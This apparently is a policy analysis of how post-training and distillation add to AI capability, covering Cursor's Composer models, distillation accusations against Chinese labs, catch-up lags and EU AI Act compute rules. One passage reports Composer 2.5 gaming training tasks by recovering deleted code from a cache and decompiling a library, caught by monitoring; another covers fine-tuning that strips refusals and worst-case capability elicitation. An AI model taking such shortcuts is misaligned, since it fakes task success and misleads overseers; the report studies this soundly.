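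For the reinforcement learning, Cursor had the model work on programming tasks in a copy of its product, with the tools customers' agents use. It scored attempts in groups, as DeepSeek did, but did not divide by the standard deviation. When every attempt in a group is equally correct, that division turns trivial differences in behaviour into large rewards and penalties.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
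|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, developer's own score | n/a | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4, tested by Cursor | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer gains most on CursorBench, but Cursor built that test from its own engineers' sessions and runs it in the environment where Composer trained. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of software repairs, Composer barely beats the score Moonshot reports for the base model. Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, gives the best evidence of real improvement, since Composer scores 11 points above even Moonshot's figure.

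Cursor's team also measured how often at least one of several attempts succeeded, and found that this rose along with the average. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush takes this as a sign that the model is learning new solution paths. Other work, including *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning: It's Sparse Policy Selection, Not Capability Learning*, argues that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. Cursor's result is reasonable evidence for Rush's view, though a solution that was once too rare to appear in a handful of attempts would look the same as a new one.

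Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from its base, a Kimi checkpoint. Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on the same checkpoint, in May 2026 and said that its own training accounted for 85 per cent of the total compute, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. By Cursor's figures, its further training used about three times the base's compute for Composer 2 and nearly six times for Composer 2.5.

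If Kimi K2.5 took about as much compute as Moonshot's earlier K2, some 3 × 10^24 FLOP, then Cursor added 9 × 10^24 for Composer 2, and the total passed 10^25. This estimate depends on percentages from Cursor, which had just been criticized for hiding that it had built on another company's model. Cursor may also have used "compute" to mean GPU-hours or money. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, so a three-quarters share of GPU-hours would be a smaller share of FLOP. Even with a generous allowance for both problems, Cursor's additions would probably exceed one-third of the base model's compute, the share at which the EU guidelines ordinarily begin to treat a downstream modifier as a provider.

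In the roughly 14 months between R1 and Composer 2, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* projected that if compute for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it might catch up with the largest total training runs within a year. Composer's reported compute split is consistent with that trend, although it includes continued pre-training. Cursor now wants to stop relying on another developer's base model. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* announced a much larger model trained from scratch with SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, using ten times as much total compute. In June, a Cursor co-founder put the increase at ten to twenty times, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*.

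### How much pre-training the gain is worth

Regulators who count FLOP would like to know what further training is worth in the unit they already use. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), by Davidson and colleagues, introduced a measure for this, the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation takes a model trained with compute C and measures its performance with an improvement, such as fine-tuning or access to a tool. It then estimates C′, the compute that would have reached the same performance without the improvement:

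compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs as well after fine-tuning as an untuned model trained with 5 × 10^24, the gain from fine-tuning is equivalent to five times the training compute. Researchers rarely train the larger model just to measure this, so Davidson's group often calculated a lower bound from published cases in which a model with the improvement beat a bigger one without it. Each estimate holds only for the model family and scale of the original experiment.

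Heim and Koessler cite post-training gains equivalent to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A fivefold gain would make a derivative of a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP perform like an ordinary model at the EU's 10^25 threshold, though the further training would add little to its FLOP count.

The gain from reasoning training is hard to express as a multiple of training compute. R1 scored 79.8 on AIME 2024 and GPT-4o scored 9.3, but V3 had already reached 39.2 without reasoning training. Comparing R1 with GPT-4o would therefore credit reinforcement learning with advantages that came from V3's data and design. Such differences can be large, as Epoch notes that Llama 3 70B took about twice V3's compute and performed markedly worse. The multiple also depends on the test, since R1 gained 41 points over V3 on AIME and five on SimpleQA.

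Epoch AI took a simpler approach to o1, whose reasoning training it guesses used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. It judges that the same amount of further pre-training would have changed GPT-4o's scores very little. Kaplan's scaling law supports this, since 10 per cent more compute lowers the loss by only about 0.5 per cent. But this estimate rests on general trends and a guess about a private model, not on a measured gain. For mathematics contests, the gain from reasoning training may be so large that no affordable amount of ordinary pre-training would match it, and a multiplier would then be of little use to a regulator.

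### What happens to safeguards

A company that serves its model over the internet can screen requests, filter answers and close accounts, but it can do none of this once someone runs the published weights on their own computer. The remaining safeguard is the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which further training can weaken or remove because it is itself a product of post-training. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal unintentionally, because it can damage abilities that the new data do not cover. Ye's group, for example, found that a student model trained on OpenThoughts traces got worse at science questions.

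Further training can also add unwanted behaviour. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, including some in which the model had to rebuild a feature missing from a codebase. As the model improved, it found workarounds. It once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor caught these workarounds with monitoring tools, which a smaller team might not have.

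The more serious worry is that somebody will train an open model to be good at something dangerous. OpenAI tested for this before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to try to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. The biology training included web browsing, and the cybersecurity training used hacking exercises. They then compared the trained models with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with other open-weight models.

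The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, which was below "High", the level at which OpenAI's safety policy calls for stronger protections. Compared with other open models, it might have slightly increased biological capability but did not substantially advance the frontier. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b stayed below High in biological and chemical risk and in cybersecurity, and another open model already scored at or near its level on most biology tests. OpenAI released the weights partly because of these results.

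OpenAI's training staff and methods are probably better than most attackers', so their failure to reach a dangerous level is stronger evidence than a failure by outsiders would be. But OpenAI was testing its own product, in two fields, with the methods of mid-2025. Better training methods will appear, and OpenAI cannot recall the weights when they do. The comparison with other open models is also a weaker reason for release than it seems, because if every developer may publish a model slightly more dangerous than the best one already public, the danger can grow a great deal even if no single release substantially increases it.

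## How much frontier capability these routes have delivered

Cursor eventually named the base model behind Composer 2 and estimated how much of the compute was its own. The Chinese developers accused of training on American models' answers have given no comparable figure, and a student model's weights don't show whose text trained it. Outsiders have to infer how much other developers' models help these companies match leading models within months, and they disagree widely. Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies follow so quickly (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). Five months after she testified, three American security agencies described distillation as the core of the same companies' strategy.

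### The accusations and the evidence for them

ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek's cheap models drew worldwide attention, OpenAI accused the company of distilling its models. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, recalls that the complaint concerned reasoning traces, which OpenAI did not show to users. OpenAI gave no count of exchanges or tokens. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek acknowledges only that the web pages used for pre-training included answers from OpenAI models.

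Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Moonshot and MiniMax mostly targeted Claude's coding and tool use, while DeepSeek targeted its reasoning and had it grade answers against rubrics. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. In June, Anthropic added Alibaba, with 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

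Anthropic published totals and descriptions but not the underlying logs. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by a Washington think tank, therefore labels the counts as provider-reported allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also has interests at stake, since it competes with these companies and argues in the same post that the campaigns justify chip export controls. Still, OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity, and Toner, who is sceptical about its importance, calls the evidence that it happens strong. Anthropic claims that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but it gives no measurement.

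The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI went further in September with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies write that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development. But a company can put a lot of effort into collecting data and gain little from it.

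Some of what the agencies published is hard to reconcile with release dates, though they may hold evidence that they cannot publish. They say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Eight of the 12 came out after R1's release in January 2025, and three (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) came out in August or September, after the stated period. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek updated during 2025, but that would not explain the three models released after the period ended. Their list of Moonshot's teachers also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model.

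The advisory claims that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had at most about six weeks to use the data. That is long enough to fine-tune a model, but almost certainly too short to pre-train one of K3's size. If the claim is right, the Fable 5 data improved a model that already had most of its general ability.

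### Denials and a countercharge

China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", ITPro reports, citing Reuters. The foreign ministry accused Washington of smearing China, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China threatened countermeasures. A memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai interprets the controversy as an American attempt to keep access to frontier AI, and competition around it, aligned with American interests.

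The countercharge is partly true. Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training Inkling. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. American companies also distil one another's models. When asked in court this year whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Elon Musk answered "Partly" and added that AI companies generally do this.

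But the two governments are describing different conduct. Moonshot and other Chinese developers publish their weights under licences that generally permit such use, so American companies have a legal way to learn from them, as Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. This difference matters for deciding who broke which rules, but much less for estimating how much a student model learned, since a model learns the same things from the same text with or without permission.

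Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a technique helps followers catch up only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders. American companies also benefit from distillation, because they distil their own largest models, including ones they have not released. A follower gains an advantage only when its teacher is better than any model it could have trained itself, because it then benefits from the extra compute and discoveries that went into that teacher.

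### What the reported volumes amount to

Anthropic counts exchanges, but training data are usually measured in tokens. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The table applies the same assumption to each company and compares the results with published datasets.

| Data | Examples or exchanges | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
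| LIMO | 817 | at most 0.013 billion |
| DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Data sufficient to distil R1 (Epoch AI) | n/a | about 4 billion |
| Fine-tuning data for Ai2's Olmo 3 | n/a | 20 billion |
| Moonshot's exchanges with Claude | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax's exchanges with Claude | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba's exchanges with Claude | 28.8 million | 290–720 billion |

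These totals depend heavily on Lambert's assumption. An agent working on a coding task may call the model dozens of times and resend the earlier text each time, so the amount of distinct text could be far smaller. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax's data would shrink to 13 billion tokens, less than Olmo 3's. Epoch AI guesses about 100 billion. The counts also don't show how much of the text the companies kept for training, and they cover only the Claude activity that Anthropic found.

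Even so, the larger volumes would be enough to change a model's post-training. Lambert thinks they could improve it meaningfully and says a tenfold increase over Olmo 3's 20 billion tokens would be very reasonable. He calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. That seems right for DeepSeek, which already had its own reasoning model and 800,000 samples from it, but small datasets can matter more for other models. In the LIMO experiment, 817 well-chosen examples made a large difference to a model that had not been trained to reason.

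The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. If DeepSeek paid $15 per million tokens, even the upper estimate of 3.8 billion tokens would have cost about $57,000, or 1 per cent of the published figure. DeepSeek may have collected much more data from other companies' models, but that data would have to cost about a hundred times as much to double the published figure.

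The training would also add little to a FLOP count. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The model uses 32 billion parameters per token, so one training pass over 85 billion tokens would take 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 0.3 per cent of that estimate.

### Why Lambert expects a modest effect

Lambert's main objection is that the strongest reasoning and coding models need large-scale reinforcement learning, which uses most of its compute to generate the model's own attempts, and a company cannot replace those with Claude's. He adds that answers from a particular teacher sometimes make a student worse for reasons nobody predicted, so finding useful data is itself research. He thinks it is fair for Anthropic to be concerned, but does not consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' post-training.

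Reinforcement learning also needs tasks and grades, and Anthropic reports that the companies used Claude to write tens of thousands of distinct tasks and to grade answers. Lambert doubts that DeepSeek had Claude grading attempts during a live training run, but a company could have Claude write the tasks once and reuse them for months. MiniMax evidently valued the data, since it redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release during the campaign.

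Lambert has a stake in the argument too. Ai2 trains its Olmo models partly on other models' outputs, and he worries that a crackdown would hurt American academics and small companies. His technical points still hold, and Epoch AI, which is more impressed by distillation, accepts his point about reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills. That would narrow but not close the gap between Anthropic and followers such as MiniMax and Z.ai, because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as those two combined. Distilling R1 into Qwen models reduced the pre-training compute needed several-fold on GPQA but at least 100-fold on MATH, and a saving that varies this much between tests is a weak basis for a general figure. There is also little evidence from broader sets of tests. Olmo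 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training.

Companies may also differ in how much they need distillation. The investor Kevin Xu argues in *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* (Interconnected) that independent Chinese developers distil because they lack good data, while those inside large technology companies can use data from their parent's products. Anthropic had not accused any of the large companies when he wrote, but it has since attributed more exchanges to Alibaba, one of the largest, than to the other three accused companies together. Alibaba may still depend on distillation less than MiniMax does, but having its own data evidently did not remove its incentive to distil.

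### How far behind the followers are

Researchers measure catch-up as a lag, the time between the release of a leading model and that of a follower that performs about as well. Most compare open-weight models with closed ones. The best open-weight models now come mostly from the Chinese companies named in the advisory, though the category also includes American models such as gpt-oss.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models since January 2026 have trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Both figures are slightly higher than the three months and 7 points Epoch AI measured earlier.

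Government testers find somewhat longer lags. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skills, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests a broader range of skills.

| Tester | Follower | Matched by | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
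| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | US frontier as a whole | about 8 months |

The AISI results come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may slightly underestimate their capability. The overall lags come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and its earlier evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

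Part of the apparent catch-up may come from tuning models to well-known tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI found it level with Opus 4.8 on GPQA, a public test, at 91.4 per cent to 90.9. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7, against 60.7 for Opus 4.8 and 78.0 for GPT-5.5, and CAISI judged it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. Some of the contrast arises because GPQA is now too easy to separate the best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares separate sets of public and private tests and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, there is less catching up for distillation to explain.

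### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter model, is the strongest case for a follower reaching the frontier. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that it finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat both in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena, and ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on text while costing 40 per cent less. SCSP puts K3 at 158 on Epoch's index and Fable 5 at 163, a gap of 5 points compared with an average of 8 earlier in the year. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. They do not think this was true of R1.

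In hacking tests, by contrast, Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32 per cent overall, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24. But it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, which the best American models achieved on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

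The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation explains this weakness. That is reasonable, because Anthropic and OpenAI block many requests for exploits on their public services, and a student model trained on answers from those services would see few finished exploits. The testers had to switch those safeguards off to measure the American models fully. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from trying, so refusals do not explain its scores. But a company that trained K3 on ordinary programming tasks, with no help from Claude, would probably see the same pattern, so the result is consistent with the advisory's claim but only weak evidence for it.

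Beating Fable 5 at front-end coding isn't strong evidence against distillation either. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet, which Anthropic had distilled from larger Opus models, once outperformed Opus.

### What else could produce a short lag

Followers can copy a method without copying a model's answers. Once OpenAI had shown with o1 that reasoning training worked, several developers built reasoning models within months. Outside language models, Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Knowing that something is possible, and roughly how, saves many failed experiments. Toner lists other channels, including researchers who change employers, theft of trade secrets and the Chinese companies' own innovations.

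The compute that followers use is smaller than the leaders' but still large. Epoch AI's estimates, some of them speculative, allow a rough comparison.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 |
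| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given score every eight months, they would account for a factor of about 1.6, leaving a factor of seven. Epoch's several-fold saving from distillation could explain most of that. So could an error in the estimate of GPT-5's compute, which Epoch marks as speculative, or a few points gained by tuning K2.5 to benchmarks. These quantities are too uncertain to determine how much each one contributed.

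Comparing Qwen3 with gpt-oss suggests that distillation alone does not explain the followers' efficiency. OpenAI could train gpt-oss on the outputs of its own best models without restriction, and it used about as much compute as Alibaba did, yet Qwen3 scored five points higher. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and OpenAI had commercial reasons not to give away its best work, but access to a stronger teacher was not enough to put gpt-oss ahead.

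Timing is the other evidence. SCSP's chart, whose values are approximate, shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widening to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from late 2024 at the earliest, so most of the narrowing came before the activity they describe. SCSP cautions that "Convergence does not establish causation". Unreported distillation may have begun earlier, since many groups were training on ChatGPT's answers in 2023. The gap might also have widened faster without distillation.

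Distillation cannot have supplied all of a follower's capability, because a follower still has to pre-train a base model and run its own reinforcement learning, and because Fable 5 appeared too late to shape more than the end of K3's training. It is also hard to believe that the effect was negligible, because companies collected more text than whole fine-tuning datasets contain and concentrated on the coding and agentic skills in which they trailed. Benchmark scores and release dates cannot show how much of the gain came from distillation rather than from better methods, more compute or test preparation.

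A developer could directly measure how much a teacher model's data contributes by post-training two copies of the same base model, one with that data and one without, and testing both on private benchmarks. DatologyAI and Microsoft ran such comparisons for synthetic data, but none of the companies named in the advisory is known to have published one. Outsiders may get a cruder test if American companies reserve their best models for selected customers. Followers that rely heavily on distillation should then fall further behind, while the others should keep roughly the same lag.

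## How the EU counts compute across a chain of models

The EU's rules start from a count of FLOP, so the EU can apply them without knowing how much of Kimi K3's ability came from Claude, which nobody outside Moonshot can measure. A developer's obligations depend on which earlier computation belongs in its count and on whether the law treats the developer as the model's provider.

The AI Act doesn't specify in detail which computation counts or when someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a provider's duties. Its preamble names some of the computation to count and accepts that people may fine-tune existing models into new ones. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the details. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission enforces this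 part of the law and has announced that it will follow them.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement arm) and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the "high-impact capabilities" that put it in this class.

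### What goes into the count

The European Commission gives "training compute" two meanings. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, and for any model that does, a provider should count cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For all other models, the provider should count only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The table shows how the Commission sorts the main items in the cumulative total.

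| Computation | In the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training the weights that a developer merged or started from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
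| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No |
| Research and failed experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computation used to generate all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. The Commission excludes that computation if the data is published, because public synthetic data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. A company that fine-tunes a model on the public OpenThoughts traces can therefore leave out the computation used to generate them with R1.

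The entry on reused weights covers most of a derivative's inherited compute. If a small company fine-tunes the largest Qwen3 model on a billion tokens, the cumulative total is about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly all of it used by Alibaba. Similarly, a merged model's total includes the compute behind each set of weights merged into it. The Commission does not explain whether to count a base once or twice when two merged derivatives share it. Counting it once seems more natural, since the base was trained only once.

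Far less upstream compute counts toward a student model's total. If Moonshot trained on 85 billion tokens of private text from Claude, the upper end of Lambert's assumption, it should count the forward passes that produced them. Anthropic has not published Claude's size, but with 200 billion active parameters those passes would take 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (8.5 × 10^10), or 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP. That is 0.6 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of Kimi K2.5's training compute. Training Claude probably took far more compute, but none of it counts toward Moonshot's total.

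White-box distillation is harder to classify. Llama 4 Maverick learned from the probabilities of its teacher, Behemoth, and Meta collected most of them while pre-training Behemoth. The Commission excludes compute used to train a teacher, so Maverick's total stays near 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If Meta had instead run Behemoth separately over the same 30 trillion tokens, those forward passes would have taken about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. They would have contributed to Maverick's capabilities without training Behemoth, so the general rule seems to include them, which would put Maverick above the 10^25 threshold. So two identical students could fall on opposite sides of the threshold because their developers ran the teacher at different times.

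### The narrower count for other models

The narrower definition applies to the 10^23 FLOP threshold above which a model ordinarily counts as general-purpose. If a small language model's parameter updates used 9 × 10^22 FLOP and generating its private synthetic data took another 3 × 10^22, its cumulative compute is 1.2 × 10^23. Only the 9 × 10^22 counts toward this threshold, so the model stays below it. Based on Epoch AI's estimate, excluding synthetic data generation would reduce the total for Microsoft's phi-4 by about a fifth.

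Neither definition clearly covers reinforcement learning, because the Commission does not discuss the attempts that a model writes during training. If these attempts are treated like synthetic data, a provider would leave them out of the narrower total, which would halve the count for a reasoning run under Epoch's formula. If they are treated as part of the update, because the update is impossible without them, the provider would include them. The second reading seems better, because even a wrong attempt changes the parameters, whereas a discarded synthetic sample does not.

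The Commission calls the 10^23 FLOP threshold an "indicative criterion", so compute alone does not decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose. A model below the threshold may exceptionally qualify if it can do a wide range of tasks well. This exception could cover a capable distilled model with a small compute count, but the Commission gives no example of a model that qualifies through it.

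### How accurate the figure must be

A provider may estimate compute by any method that, in its best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent. The true figure behind a reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, a range that includes the systemic-risk threshold. The margin is meant for honest uncertainty, and providers may not use it to pick the lowest figure in the range. The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions, and a notification that a model meets the threshold should give the estimate to two significant figures.

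For most language models, a provider can use the familiar formula of six times parameters times tokens. The alternative starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × rated speed × share of that speed achieved

One example in the guidelines is an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. At 300 trillion FLOP per second per chip and 50 per cent utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP. Providers should first estimate compute before pre-training begins and keep tracking the total, because later training can take a model over the threshold.

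A 30 per cent margin of error is comfortable for pre-training but tight for reinforcement learning. For R1-Zero, estimates based on tokens and on GPU-hours differ by a factor of three to eleven, depending on how busy the chips were. DeepSeek's own estimate should be much better because it has records that outsiders lack. An outsider checking that estimate, or a company that wants to build on the model, would have trouble getting within a factor of two of the true figure.

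### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model. Further training therefore adds to that model's compute total and does not create a second set of duties. The guidelines treat DeepSeek's work on V3 and R1 this way, as well as Alibaba's post-training of each Qwen3 model.

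A different company that changes the model is a downstream modifier. It becomes the provider of the modified model only if its work significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion for such a change is that

compute used for the modification > 1/3 × training compute of the original model

For ordinary training, this comparison reduces to a count of tokens. Let P be the number of parameters, D the original training tokens and M the modifier's tokens. The modifier exceeds the threshold when 6 × P × M is more than a third of 6 × P × D. P cancels, so M must exceed a third of D. To become the provider of a Qwen3 model of any size, a company would have to train it on more than 12 trillion tokens. The Commission chose a relative threshold because a fixed number of FLOP would let modifiers of small models train on much more data than modifiers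 of large ones before any duties began.

The rule treats models of different sizes alike, but its threshold depends on how much pre-training the original developer did. When a developer overtrains a small model, each extra token raises the amount of compute a later modifier can use before becoming a provider. A company could do the same further training on two base models of equal size and ability and become a provider only for the one trained with less compute.

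Many developers do not publish their training compute. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the modifier's limit at a third of 10^25 FLOP when the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 when it does not. These limits are usually stricter than those based on the actual figure. If the undisclosed figure were 9 × 10^24, the limit would be 3.3 × 10^22 instead of 3 × 10^24, about ninety times lower. Modifiers therefore usually benefit when developers publish their compute. An open-weight model's size is usually public, so modifiers can often estimate its training compute if they also know roughly how much text it was trained on.

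The Commission expects a modification of this size to change the model enough to interest regulators and companies that use it, which justifies new documentation. The modification probably also used a lot of data, which justifies a copyright policy and a training summary. If the original model poses systemic risk, its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how the modification would alter that risk.

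### What the modifier then owes

A modifier that crosses the compute threshold with an ordinary general-purpose model needs to document only its changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. A modifier that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, publishes the weights and doesn't charge for it doesn't need the documentation or the representative, but still needs the copyright policy and the summary.

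The duties are much heavier if the original model already poses systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties. An open-source licence does not reduce these duties.

The one-third test may not apply to a customer who fine-tunes a closed model through the owner's online service, because the owner could count as the modifier. Control over the weights is an important factor in deciding this. A company can also become a provider without training anything. If a model's developer has clearly excluded the EU from its distribution, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the model's provider.

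### The rule applied to real and invented chains

Only the first case in the table follows directly from the guidelines. The others are interpretations of the text, not rulings by the Commission or a court. Amounts are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Modification by another company | Original | One third | Added | Total | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1's reinforcement learning, highest estimate | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.66 | 4.0 | No |
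| Large run on a base near the threshold | 9.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 11.9 | Probably not |
| Slightly larger run on the same base | 9.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 12.1 | Yes, probably with systemic-risk duties |
| Third modifier in a chain | 9.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 11.4 | Probably not |
| Cursor's Composer 2 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 17.4 | 23.2 | Yes, probably with systemic-risk duties |

If a company other than DeepSeek had turned V3 into R1, it would have no obligations to the AI Office for that change, even though R1 scores twice as high as V3 on a hard mathematics test. The highest estimate of the compute used for the reinforcement learning is a fifth of V3's pre-training compute, well under the one-third threshold.

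The second row shows a possible gap in the rules, in which a model meets the condition for presumed systemic risk but nobody has to report it. A developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the Act does not presume systemic risk. Another company then modifies the model using 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission includes the compute behind reused weights, so the modified model's cumulative total is 1.19 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. But the duty to notify falls on a provider, and the modifier does not count as one under the one-third criterion. The original developer does not seem responsible either, since it must track only development done by itself or on its behalf.

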